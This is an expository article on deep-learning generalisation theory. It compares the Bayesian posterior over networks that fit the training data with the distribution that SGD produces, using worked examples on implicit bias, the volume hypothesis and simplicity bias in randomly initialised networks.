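# When random sampling of a network's parameters predicts what gradient descent learns, and when an implicit bias term is needed

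## What are the two distributions being compared?

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network affects the next. The parameter values together determine which function the network computes, such as one that maps images to labels. Training changes the parameters until the network's outputs match a set of examples. In a large network, many parameter settings do this, but they can produce different outputs for examples outside the set.

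Both distributions describe how well networks that fit their training data perform on new data. The first is for networks whose parameters are picked at random from all the settings that fit, and the second is for networks that reached their fit by training. If the two distributions agree, training adds little beyond finding a fit, and the reason for good performance on new data must lie in the design of the network and the random numbers it starts from. If they disagree, the training method itself favours some fits over others.

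### Training and the many ways to fit

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the standard vocabulary. A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. A training set S is a list of inputs with their correct labels, and a classifier's training error is the fraction of S that it gets wrong. Its true risk, which is what matters in use, is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. Computing the true risk requires knowing the source, so researchers hold back some labelled examples as a test set and measure the test error, the fraction of the test set that the classifier gets wrong. A network with zero training error generalises well if its test error is also low.

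Training starts from a random initialisation: the weights begin as small random numbers, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. Gradient descent computes the slope of L with respect to every parameter and takes a small step downhill, over and over:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, ∇L is the list of slopes, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from part of the training set, commonly a small batch of examples (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). One pass through the training set is an epoch. The starting values and the batches are chosen at random, so repeated runs on the same data generally end at different parameters.

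They can end at different parameters and still all fit, because the networks in question are overparameterised: they have more parameters than the data can pin down. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a plain linear model already behaves this way once it has more weights than data points. Take a model with two weights that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and give it a single training example with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. The weights (1, 1) fit perfectly. So do (2, 0) and (−5, 7). On the new input (1, 0) these three settings output 1, 2 and −5, and nothing in the training data favours one answer over another. (Wilson also notes that large language models are in many cases not overparameterised, so the question in its pure form belongs mostly to networks that can drive their training error to zero.)

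*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) contains the best-known demonstration for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones and trained standard networks on it. The networks still reached zero training error, with test error no better than chance, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. The same architectures generalise well when trained on the real labels. These networks can therefore represent many functions that do not generalise, so their capacity alone cannot explain why training on real labels finds functions that do.

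### From parameters to functions

Different parameter settings can give a network the same behaviour. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) studies networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights of one layer in these networks by a positive number multiplies every output by that number, so every predicted label stays the same. Infinitely many settings therefore give the same classifier. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map M, which takes a setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes. An optimiser such as SGD changes the parameters, but test error depends only on the function they produce.

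*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines a function by the labels a network gives on the training set and a small test set, because labels for every possible image would be impossible to list. In the main experiment, networks classify handwritten digits as even or odd, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. The paper considers only networks with zero training error, which all give the same labels on the training images, so a function can be written as a string of 100 zeros and ones, one for each test image. Two networks that agree on those 100 images count as the same function even if they differ elsewhere.

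There are 2^100 such strings, about 1.3 × 10^30. More than half get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. If a network that fits the training images were equally likely to compute any of the strings, it would do no better than coin-flipping on the test set. For such networks to generalise, the probabilities of the strings must be very unequal. The formulas of Mingard and colleagues express these probabilities for random networks and for trained ones.

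They begin with a network that has had no training at all. Draw its parameters from a distribution P_par(θ), typically a simple one such as a Gaussian. The prior over functions is the probability that the network then computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1{M(θ) = f} P_par(θ) dθ

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up the probability of all the settings that produce f. A function has a high prior if many settings, or very probable ones, produce it.

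Next comes the training set. Mingard and colleagues use a likelihood of 0 or 1: P(S|f) is 1 if f gives the correct label on every training example and 0 if it misses even one. Bayes' rule then gives the Bayesian posterior:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

The denominator P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set, which is also the chance that a randomly drawn network fits it. Conditioning removes every function that makes a training mistake and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The ratios between the remaining functions do not change, so a function that was a thousand times more probable than another before conditioning is still a thousand times more probable afterwards. Any preference P_B has among functions that fit therefore comes from the prior, not from gradient descent.

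The optimiser distribution describes what training does instead:

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1{M(θ_f) = f} P_OPT(θ_f|θ_i, S) P̃_par(θ_i) dθ_i dθ_f

Here θ_i is the initial setting, drawn from the initialisation distribution P̃_par, and θ_f is the final one. (P̃_par can differ from P_par, though both are usually simple distributions of the same kind.) The middle factor is the probability that the optimiser, started at θ_i, ends at θ_f. With plain gradient descent, each θ_i leads to exactly one θ_f, so P_OPT(f|S) is the share of starting points that lead to f. With SGD, the same θ_i can lead to different θ_f depending on the choice of batches.

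The definition of P_OPT includes a stopping rule. Mingard and colleagues stop a run after the first epoch with no training errors and discard runs that never reach that point. In some experiments, which they label "overtraining", they continue for a set number of further epochs. Each choice could in principle give a different P_OPT. To estimate P_OPT, they train between 10,000 and a million networks from new random initializations and count how often each string of test labels occurs.

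### From functions to test error

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, arrived at a similar pair of distributions from a different direction. They study networks that infer the law of motion of a physical or biological system from recorded time series, and they wanted to know how such a network behaves in regimes that the recordings never covered. For this purpose the identity of each function matters less than its error. They write Θ_0 for the fitting set, all parameter settings with zero (in practice near zero) error on the training domain, and define the learnability distribution over test errors ε:

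p(ε|S) = (1 / vol(Θ_0)) × ∫ 1{err(θ) = ε} dθ, with the integral taken over Θ_0

Here err(θ) is the test error of the network with parameters θ, and vol(Θ_0) is the volume of the fitting set. The distribution p(ε|S) gives the fraction of that volume whose networks have test error ε. The more of the distribution is at zero, the better the training data determine the right behaviour on other inputs. Göring and colleagues call a problem strictly learnable when every network that fits the training data has zero test error.

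They set beside it the trained-model distribution, which they write p_SGD:

p_SGD(ε|S) = ∫∫ 1{err(θ_f) = ε} p_opt(θ_f|θ_i, S) p_ini(θ_i) dθ_i dθ_f

This is the probability that a training run from a random start ends with test error ε. The factors p_ini and p_opt correspond to P̃_par and P_OPT(θ_f|θ_i, S) above, respectively. The formula does not by itself require the run to end in the fitting set, whereas Mingard and colleagues discard runs that end outside it.

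Göring and colleagues introduced the learnability distribution for models of dynamical systems, but the formula requires only parameters, a training error and a test error. It therefore also applies to other models, such as image classifiers.

Plain volume can be zero or infinite, however. In the two-weight example, the settings that fit form a line in a plane, and a line has no area, so vol(Θ_0) is zero unless we allow a small training error. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) does this by counting a setting as a fit when its training loss falls below a threshold. For ReLU classifiers, scaling up the weights never changes a label, so the fitting set is unbounded and its volume is infinite. One remedy is to weight each setting by its probability under the initialisation distribution, which keeps the total finite.

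With that weighting the two vocabularies join up. Take all the functions that fit S and have test error ε, and add up their posterior probabilities. Each P_B(f|S) is P(f) divided by P(S), and each P(f) is an integral over the settings that compute f. Put those settings together and they make up precisely the part of Θ_0 with test error ε. Hence

Σ P_B(f|S) = (1 / P(S)) × ∫ 1{err(θ) = ε} P_par(θ) dθ, again over Θ_0

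The right-hand side is the learnability distribution with dθ replaced by P_par(θ) dθ and vol(Θ_0) replaced by P(S), the weighted volume of the fitting set. If P_par is uniform over a bounded box of parameters, its constant density cancels, leaving the formula of Göring and colleagues for that box. Likewise, grouping P_OPT by test error gives the trained-model distribution, as long as both include the same runs.

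An invented example shows how grouping functions by test error works and what information it loses. Suppose the test set has two images, both with true label 1, and 1,000 out of a million random networks fit the training data. Of these, 600 label the test images 11, 200 label them 10, 100 label them 01 and 100 label them 00. The posterior probabilities are then 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Grouping by error gives a probability of 0.6 for no mistakes, 0.3 for one and 0.1 for two. Now suppose that of 1,000 training runs, 600 end at 11, 100 at 10, 200 at 01 and 100 at 00. The distribution of test error is the same, but training produces the function 10 half as often as the posterior predicts and 01 twice as often. Agreement function by function is therefore the stricter test, because it guarantees agreement in test error but is not guaranteed by it.

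### Guess and Check

The most direct way to sample the posterior is to draw random parameter vectors until one classifies the whole training set correctly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues used this optimiser, called Guess and Check, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. It takes no gradient steps, and failed guesses don't influence later ones.

Alexander and colleagues note that running the search once is equivalent to a single draw from the posterior. Let p be the chance that one guess fits, and a the chance that it both fits and belongs to some group of interest, such as the networks with test error below 5%. The probability that the search ends on guess k with a member of that group is (1 − p)^(k−1) × a, since the first k − 1 guesses must all fail. Summing over all k gives a/p, the conditional probability of the group given a fit. Over many repeated searches, the histogram of test errors approaches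 the learnability distribution, weighted by the distribution that supplied the guesses. Peleg and Hein observe that when guesses are drawn uniformly from a bounded region, the success rate is proportional to the volume of the fitting set.

Guess and Check needs 1/p guesses on average, and p shrinks quickly as the training set grows. As a baseline, Peleg and Hein use a function that labels n examples by coin flips. It fits all of them with probability 1/2^n, which means about 65,000 guesses for 16 examples and over four billion for 32. Random networks do not follow this baseline exactly, but Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) report in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Peleg and Hein's experiments stopped at 32 training examples. Guess and Check is infeasible with 10,000 training images, so Mingard and colleagues instead estimated P_B through the NNGP, a kernel that describes the random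 initial functions of infinitely wide networks. This let them use more data, but their estimate is an approximation.

Chiang and colleagues proposed Guess and Check to test what is now called the volume hypothesis, the claim that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a far larger volume than those that generalise badly. Alexander and colleagues define "volume" as posterior probability, and under that definition the hypothesis is that Guess and Check will generalise well. Volumes can easily differ greatly when there are many parameters. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains, a region that is twice as wide along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume, which is a factor of about 10^30 for only 100 parameters. Experiments are needed to determine whether the wide regions are also the ones that generalise.

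The volume hypothesis concerns only the learnability distribution, so it can hold even when the two distributions differ. If most of the fitting set had a test error near 5% while trained networks reached 1%, well-generalising fits would fill most of the volume, but an implicit bias term would still be needed to explain the remaining four percentage points. The hypothesis would fail if both distributions were at chance, even if they matched perfectly.

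## When do the two distributions coincide, and what does the implicit bias term add?

Göring and colleagues give two conditions under which the trained-model distribution equals the learnability distribution. Training must always end in the fitting set Θ_0, and it must not prefer some parts of that set to others. When training does end in the fitting set but has preferences, they correct for them with one extra factor:

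p_SGD(ε|S) = (1 / vol(Θ_0)) × ∫ 1{err(θ) = ε} p_bias(θ) dθ, with the integral taken over Θ_0

The factor p_bias(θ) is the implicit bias term. Without it, the right-hand side is the learnability distribution.

There is a slip in the appendix where they introduce this formula. It assumes that the optimiser always converges to a model with "zero generalization error". If that were true, every trained network would be perfect on the test data, all of p_SGD would sit at ε = 0, and the term would have nothing interesting to correct. The argument needs zero training error, which is what puts the final parameters inside Θ_0. (The appendix also measures error over the whole range of conditions in one formula and over the test conditions alone in the others. The comparison requires the same error on both sides, and here that is the test error.)

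### Where the term comes from

The appendix states the formula without deriving p_bias, but the derivation is short. Let q(θ) be the probability density of the final parameters over all training runs:

q(θ) = ∫ p_opt(θ|θ_i, S) p_ini(θ_i) dθ_i

If every run ends in Θ_0, the probability of test error ε is the integral of q over the part of Θ_0 that has this error. Multiplying and dividing by vol(Θ_0) gives the formula above, with

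p_bias(θ) = vol(Θ_0) × q(θ)

A uniform draw from the fitting set has density 1/vol(Θ_0), and p_bias is the ratio of q to that density. It is not a probability, despite the letter p. In a region where p_bias equals 3, training ends three times as often as a uniform draw would. Because q integrates to 1, p_bias averages 1 over the fitting set, so training can favour some fits only by reaching others less often than a uniform draw would. If the reference is the Bayesian posterior instead of volume, the ratio becomes q(θ) P(S) / P_par(θ), and its posterior average is again 1.

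Averaging p_bias over all the fits that share a test error ε gives the factor by which training raises or lowers the probability of that error:

p_SGD(ε|S) = p(ε|S) × (average of p_bias over fits with test error ε)

The mean test error of trained networks minus that of random fits therefore equals the covariance between err(θ) and p_bias(θ) over the fitting set. Training has lower error than random sampling on average only if it favours fits with lower error. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes implicit bias as a preference for solutions that generalise well. The definition of p_bias doesn't require this preference, so a training method that favours fits that generalise badly also has an implicit bias.

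If some runs end outside Θ_0, no choice of p_bias can make the formula correct, because the integral covers only Θ_0. Discarding those runs, as Mingard and colleagues do, avoids the problem. Allowing a small training error in Θ_0 helps only if the tolerance is at least as large as the error remaining after training.

### A classifier with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how much p_bias can vary. The model is a classifier with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), that labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If z is a training input multiplied by its label, the classifier is right on that example when w·z is positive, that is, when w points within 90 degrees of z.

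Suppose there are two such vectors, both of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. If we measure angles from the line halfway between them, they point at +60 and −60 degrees, and w fits both examples when its direction lies between −30 and +30 degrees. Suppose also that the true labels come from a classifier that points at +10 degrees, and that new inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. A classifier whose direction is *a* degrees from the true one then mislabels a fraction *a*/180 of them.

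A random fit is equally likely to point anywhere in the arc. The arc extends 40 degrees below the true direction and 20 degrees above it, so the average distance from the truth is (40²/2 + 20²/2)/60 = 16.7 degrees. The average test error of a random fit is therefore 9.3%.

This calculation already depends on a choice of reference, because the fitting set is a wedge of infinite area and p_bias is undefined until one fixes a bounded region or a prior. A disc centred on the origin, or a Gaussian with equal variance in both weights, makes all directions equally likely and gives the 9.3%. A square box favours some directions over others. If the direction through the middle of the arc is perpendicular to two of the square's sides, the box contains more area per degree near the edges of the arc than at the middle, and the average error rises to 9.6%. The size of the box doesn't affect this figure,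 because enlarging the box scales every slice by the same factor.

Infinite volume can also occur in models that aren't classifiers. Göring and colleagues note that in one of their models of dynamical systems, multiplying one weight matrix by a positive number c and dividing the next by c leaves the model unchanged. The equivalent settings therefore extend to infinity even when the outputs themselves are fixed. Pakman and colleagues avoid this by restricting every weight to +1 or −1. A network with N weights then has 2^N settings, and its "volume" is a count of settings.

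### Agreement in parameters, functions and errors

If the final parameters are spread evenly over the fitting set, p_bias is 1 everywhere and the two error distributions agree. They also agree if p_bias only averages 1 within each group of fits that share a test error.

In the two-weight model, a direction 15 degrees above the truth has the same error as one 15 degrees below it. A training method could behave like random sampling except that, whenever it would end between +10 and +30 degrees, it ends at the mirror image across the true direction, between −10 and +10. Its p_bias is 2 between −10 and +10, 0 above +10, and 1 below −10. Each error level occurs as often as it does under random sampling, so the mean error is still 9.3%. But the method never produces the classifiers above +10 degrees, which make up a third of those that random sampling produces.

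Two distributions over functions can also match when the distributions over parameters differ. For example, a method that picked the direction of w uniformly from the arc and always set the length of w to 1 would produce each classifier as often as random sampling does, but its final parameters would all lie on a curve, which has no area.

The total variation distance, TV, puts these cases on one scale. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For trained networks and random fits,

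TV(test errors) ≤ TV(functions) ≤ TV(parameters) = ½ × (average of |p_bias − 1|)

The inequalities hold because any event about test errors is also an event about functions, and any event about functions is also an event about parameters. The equality on the right requires p_bias to exist. The three distances are 0, 1/3 and 1/3 for the mirror-image method, and 0, 0 and 1 for the method that fixes the length at 1. Since errors lie between 0 and 1, the mean test errors differ by at most the leftmost distance.

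Mingard and colleagues report a case in which two methods had similar errors but produced different functions. They compared the NNGP with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how infinitely wide networks change under gradient descent with tiny steps. In classifying digits as even or odd, the mean test errors were 1.61% for the NNGP and 1.69% for the NTK. But functions that never appeared in ten million NTK samples made up 22.5% of the NNGP sample by probability, so the distance between the two samples in functions is at least 0.225.

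Mingard and colleagues argue that the prior can be the main cause of what training finds even if the two distributions don't match exactly. A function's probability under training is its posterior probability times the average of p_bias over the parameter settings that compute it. They think of the posterior probability as the volume of a basin in parameter space, and of the probability under training as the volume of starting points from which training leads to that basin. If basin volumes range over hundreds of orders of magnitude, then the optimiser's preferences, which may change a probability by a factor of ten, hardly affect which functions are likely and which are practically impossible.

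That is a reasonable argument about rankings but a weaker one about test error. In an invented case with two functions, one has posterior probability 0.9 and a test error of 1%, and the other has probability 0.1 and an error of 5%, so the mean error is 1.4%. If training multiplies the first probability by 0.5 and the second by 5.5, the mean becomes 3.2%. Both factors are within one order of magnitude, so both functions would lie near the diagonal on a logarithmic plot, even though the mean error has more than doubled.

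Langevin training, which adds random noise to each gradient step, targets the posterior directly. *Lecture notes* (2026) equates studying a network in the Bayesian setting with studying one trained this way until its weights reach an equilibrium distribution. This posterior usually weights parameter settings by their loss, rather than only by whether they fit the training data. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that letting the noise vanish after equilibrium can give a different result from letting it vanish before training starts. Ordinary gradient descent without noise corresponds to the second case. SGD does have noise, but its strength varies by direction, and Mingard and colleagues warn that equilibrium arguments may hold only on prohibitively long time-scales. Most of their own runs stop when the network first fits the training data.

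### The same optimiser, stopped early and late

We now train the two-weight classifier by gradient descent, starting from a random direction. The loss is the logistic loss, which is the sum of log(1 + exp(−w·z)) over the two training vectors z.

One start in six already points into the 60-degree arc. If training stops at the first fit, these runs never move, and they are 16.7 degrees from the truth on average. The rest move until they fit both examples. With very small steps, they stop at the edge of the arc, half at +30 degrees and half at −30 by symmetry. Those edges are 20 and 40 degrees from the truth, so these runs average 30 degrees from it. The mean distance over all runs is (1/6) × 16.7 + (5/6) × 30 = 27.8 degrees, an error of 15.4%.

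If the same runs continue, w turns towards the middle of the arc in all of them. The logistic loss shrinks as w·z grows but never reaches zero, so w keeps getting longer. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if some linear classifier fits the data and the steps are small enough, the direction of w converges from any starting point to the one with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest value of w·z over the training examples, divided by the length of w. With two training vectors of equal length, the largest margin is at 0 degrees, which is 10 degrees from the true direction, so the error is 5.6%.

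With the same data, optimiser and starting points, training that stops at once averages 15.4% and training that runs to convergence reaches 5.6%, while random fits average 9.3%. Whether gradient descent does better or worse than random sampling here therefore depends on when training stops. Convergence can also be slow. Soudry and colleagues show that for almost every dataset the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, whereas the loss falls like 1/t.

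Late stopping does not always help, either. If the training vector at +60 degrees is made twice as long and nothing else changes, the same directions fit, so the posterior over classifiers and its average error of 9.3% stay the same. But the longer vector now reaches a large w·z more easily, so the direction with the largest margin moves away from it, to about −10.9 degrees. Gradient descent run to convergence then has an error of 11.6%, worse than the average random fit. Doubling the other vector instead moves the direction to +10.9 degrees and gives an error of 0.5%. The lengths of the inputs affect gradient descent but not random sampling, which depends only on whether w fits the labels.

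Under either stopping rule, p_bias cannot be defined as an ordinary function. With early stopping, five runs in six end on the two edges of the wedge, which have zero area. Inside the wedge, p_bias is 1/6 everywhere, relative to the distribution that supplied the starting points. Its average is therefore 1/6 when it should be 1, and the missing 5/6 is on the boundary, where the ratio is infinite. In a realistic problem, a random start is very unlikely to fit already, so practically every run would end on the boundary. Steps of ordinary size carry the parameters slightly past the boundary, so a density may exist, but it has a narrow peak whose height depends on the step size.

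At convergence there is no final w, because the logistic loss has no finite minimum when a linear classifier can separate the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with regression, where the perfect fits are finite points that training can reach. For the classifier, only the direction that w approaches is meaningful. In the example, this direction is a single point on the arc, which again has no length.

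Comparing functions or test errors avoids this problem, because a finite test set allows only finitely many of each. In the plane, each test input either cuts the arc at one point or misses it, and each resulting piece of the arc corresponds to one function. Runs that stop at an edge of the arc fall in one of the two outermost pieces. The ratio P_OPT(f|S) / P_B(f|S) is therefore well defined for every function with positive posterior probability, even where p_bias(θ) is not.

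### One random fit or the vote of many

The 9.3% is the average error of single random fits, whereas Bayesian prediction usually means combining the whole posterior. *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (Bernstein, Farhang and Yue, 2021) distinguishes a Gibbs classifier, which predicts with one random draw from the posterior, from a Bayes classifier, which predicts with the majority vote over all draws.

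In the two-weight model, each new input splits the arc of fitting directions into those that label it +1 and those that label it −1. The larger part always contains the middle of the arc, so a majority vote over the arc agrees with the classifier at 0 degrees on every input. The vote's error is 5.6%, the same as that of gradient descent run to convergence on vectors of equal length. A trained network can therefore have a much lower error than the average posterior sample but do no better than a majority vote of those samples.

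The tie is exact because the example is symmetric. *Expectation Propagation for approximate Bayesian inference* (2013) shows a similar case with three training points, where the directions that fit the data span 135 degrees. A classifier near the middle of that range comes closer to the vote than the maximum-margin classifier does.

In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) calculated the errors of linear classifiers with very many weights. The labels come from a hidden linear classifier with random weights, and α is the number of training examples per weight. When α is large, the posterior vote attains the lowest possible error, about 0.4417/α, and the maximum-margin classifier's error is about 0.500/α.

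Their formulas also give the error of a single posterior draw. If q_b is the cosine of the angle between a draw and the true weights, the draw errs with probability arccos(q_b)/π and the vote errs with probability arccos(√q_b)/π. As q_b approaches 1, the draw's error approaches √2 times the vote's, or about 0.625/α. In this limit, the maximum-margin classifier makes 20% fewer mistakes than a single draw and 13% more than the vote.

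In this kind of model the vote is always more accurate than a single draw, as *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) notes from the same type of formula. In general, the vote can be less accurate than the average draw, but its error is at most twice as high, because at least half of the draws are wrong whenever the vote is wrong. Suppose there are three equally likely fits, and two of them are wrong on a tenth of the inputs while none is wrong on the rest. The vote then errs 10% of the time and a single draw 6.7%. At the other extreme, *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) describes voters who are each barely better than chance but whose mistakes are spread so evenly that the majority is right on every example.

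Bernstein and colleagues offer a reason why training a neural network might imitate the majority vote of its posterior. When an infinitely wide network fits its labels with margin γ, its prediction on a new input is a fixed term plus a random term proportional to σ^L/γ, where σ is the scale of the weights and L is the number of layers. As the margin grows relative to the weights, the randomly drawn networks all come to agree with the fixed term, which approximates the majority vote for a wide network.

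They tested the idea by classifying digits as even or odd, using networks of seven layers, each 1,000 units wide. They trained 501 networks to small margins, with random target values of the correct sign, and one network to a large margin. The single network matched the vote of the 501, and both did better than the average small-margin network. This is suggestive, but the 501 networks came from an optimiser, so they are only a substitute for posterior samples.

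For the digit task, Mingard and colleagues report a mean error of 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the NNGP. Both figures average the errors of single functions, one per training run or per posterior draw, so they do not show how SGD compares with a vote across posterior draws.

### Does the term explain anything?

An obvious objection to p_bias is that it can absorb any mismatch. If a training method's final parameters have a density on the fitting set, dividing that density by the uniform one gives a p_bias that makes the formula of Göring and colleagues true. This works whether the method favors the best fits or the worst. Attributing the difference between trained networks and random fits to p_bias therefore only restates that they differ.

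The objection is correct about the formula, but a similar objection applies to appeals to volume. Pakman and colleagues write that volume, as a foundational explanation, is "either tautological or ill-defined", because whether a fit generalises well depends on data outside the training set. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, which can be defined from the network and its random parameters alone. An explanation in terms of p_bias likewise needs to rest on something we can know about the training method before we see the test errors.

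One can estimate the ratio P_OPT(f|S) / P_B(f|S) by training many networks and sampling the posterior, for each function that appears often enough in both. Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the size of the test set means roughly squaring the number of samples. The measured ratio also describes just one experiment. It begins to explain something when it also holds for a dataset or stopping rule on which nobody has measured it.

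The theorem of Soudry and colleagues derives the final direction from the training vectors and the update rule, without using test data, and running the algorithm could have refuted it. In the two-weight model, it predicts the 5.6% and the change to 11.6% or 0.5% when one vector doubles in length. Soudry and colleagues also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent and that an adaptive method such as Adam changes the bias. Changing the optimiser doesn't affect the learnability distribution, so any change in the results must come from p_bias.

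Whether a derived bias depends on the starting point varies with the loss. According to *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018), neither the starting point nor the step size affects the final direction under the logistic loss, but the starting point does affect the solution under losses such as the squared error. In the regression example with training input (1, 1) and target 2, every gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. A run from (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1), and a run from (4, 0) ends at (3, −1). On the new input (1, 0), the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 3.

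For most networks nobody has such a rule, and one may not always exist. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (2020) constructs learning problems, all with convex losses, in which broad classes of implicit regularisers cannot explain how well SGD generalises. A ratio of densities may still exist in those problems, but they lack a measure of simplicity or size that SGD could be said to minimise among the solutions that fit the data. Without such a measure, p_bias only describes where the training runs ended.

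## Which functions do randomly initialised networks favour?

The argument that basin volumes can outweigh an optimiser's biases works only if the prior over functions is very far from uniform. To explain good generalisation, the prior must also favour the functions people want networks to learn.

### Random networks with seven binary inputs

A Boolean function of seven inputs outputs 0 or 1 for each of the 2^7 = 128 input combinations, so we can write it as a string of 128 bits. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled them with a network that has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and can express almost all of them. They drew the parameters at random between ten million and ten billion times, from Gaussian and uniform distributions with several variances, and counted how often each function appeared.

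With a uniform prior, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In the experiment the frequencies covered as many orders of magnitude as the sample could resolve, and the choice of parameter distribution made little difference. Ranked from most to least common, the functions followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank r:

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r)

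The formula has no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41, a range of 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities much below 10^−10, so about three quarters of that range is extrapolation.

The common functions were simple. Simplicity is standardly measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute it for every string, so researchers use a stand-in, K(f), usually based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which scans a string and adds each new pattern to a dictionary. For a 128-bit string, K(f) is 7 times the number of patterns, averaged over a forward and a backward scan. A constant function has the minimum value of 7, and a string without regularities has a value well over 100.

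Valle Pérez and colleagues found that all the high-probability functions had low K. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. These measures agree only roughly, and it is an open question which best captures the regularity of real data.

### The complexity bound and its limits

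The data fit a bound that holds for many kinds of input-output map:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network and on the complexity measure, but not on f. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the upper bound by a factor of 2^a.

The bound comes from a data compression argument. Suppose a map has a short description and random inputs produce the output x with probability p. The description determines the probability of every output, so we can assign shorter codes to more common outputs, giving x a code of about log₂(1/p) bits. The map's description and this code together form a program for x. The Kolmogorov complexity K of x is therefore at most log₂(1/p) plus a constant, and rearranging gives p ≤ 2^(−K + constant).

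*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) describes several limits of this argument. The rigorous result holds only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. Nobody fully understands why computable approximations work so well on small systems. The argument shows that any strong bias must favour simple functions, but not that networks have a bias. Since the bound depends only weakly on the network, it may also fail to capture differences between architectures that matter in practice.

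The bound is also only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. Parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1, can be written in one line of code. But *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained on parity can do worse than chance on unseen inputs. This is probably because flipping any one bit changes the correct answer, so a network that tends to give similar inputs the same label will tend to be wrong.

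The 2019 paper proves that the bias exists for one very small network, a perceptron with n binary inputs and no threshold term, which outputs 1 when w·x is positive. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged, then t, the number of the 2^n possible inputs labelled 1, takes each value from 0 to 2^n − 1 with probability 2^(−n). This is because, for any fixed sizes of the weights, the 2^n choices of sign are equally likely and each gives a different t. With two weights of sizes 1 and 2, for example, the weights (1, 2) label three inputs 1, (−1, 2) label two, (1, −2) label one and (−1, −2) label none.

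With seven inputs, t = 0 and t = 1 each have probability 1/128, but only the constant function has t = 0, while seven functions have t = 1. Each value of t near 64 also has probability 1/128, but far more functions have that value, so each one is much less likely on average. For infinitely wide networks, Mingard and colleagues also prove that adding ReLU layers strengthens this preference for lopsided functions.

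Lopsidedness is a crude kind of simplicity, though. The function that copies its last input, 0101…, is perfectly balanced but also very simple. Among the functions with t = 64, the seven most frequent in a sample of 10^8 were this one and the six that copy one of the other inputs. The theorem doesn't cover this preference for simple functions among those with the same t. The preference was weaker with uniformly distributed weights than with Gaussian ones.

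### How uneven is uneven enough?

Complex functions are individually rare, but there are a great many of them. The number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−aK), the chance that a random network computes any function of complexity K is proportional to

P(K) ~ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

At a = 1 the two effects cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. At a = 0.8, each function with 100 more bits of complexity is 2^80 times less likely, but all the functions at that level together are 2^20, or about a million, times more likely. A network can therefore have a strong bias towards simple functions and still almost always compute a complex one.

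Mingard (2025) points out in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that the case a = 1 also leads to Zipf's law. A function of complexity K has about 2^K functions ranked above it and a probability of about 2^(−K), so its probability times its rank is roughly constant. The thesis finds the same law in random fully connected, convolutional, graph and transformer networks, using 10^8 draws for each.

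The thesis then proves that flatter priors lead to worse generalisation. It considers a prior proportional to 1/rank^α, with the functions ranked in the most helpful order possible: the correct function first, then the rest by how many labels they get wrong. For α below 1, the test error of posterior samples stays above a positive floor even as the number of inputs goes to infinity, while at α = 1 the floor is zero. When half of the inputs are in the training set, the thesis's formula gives a floor of 29% for α = 0.5 and 0.2% for α = 0.9.

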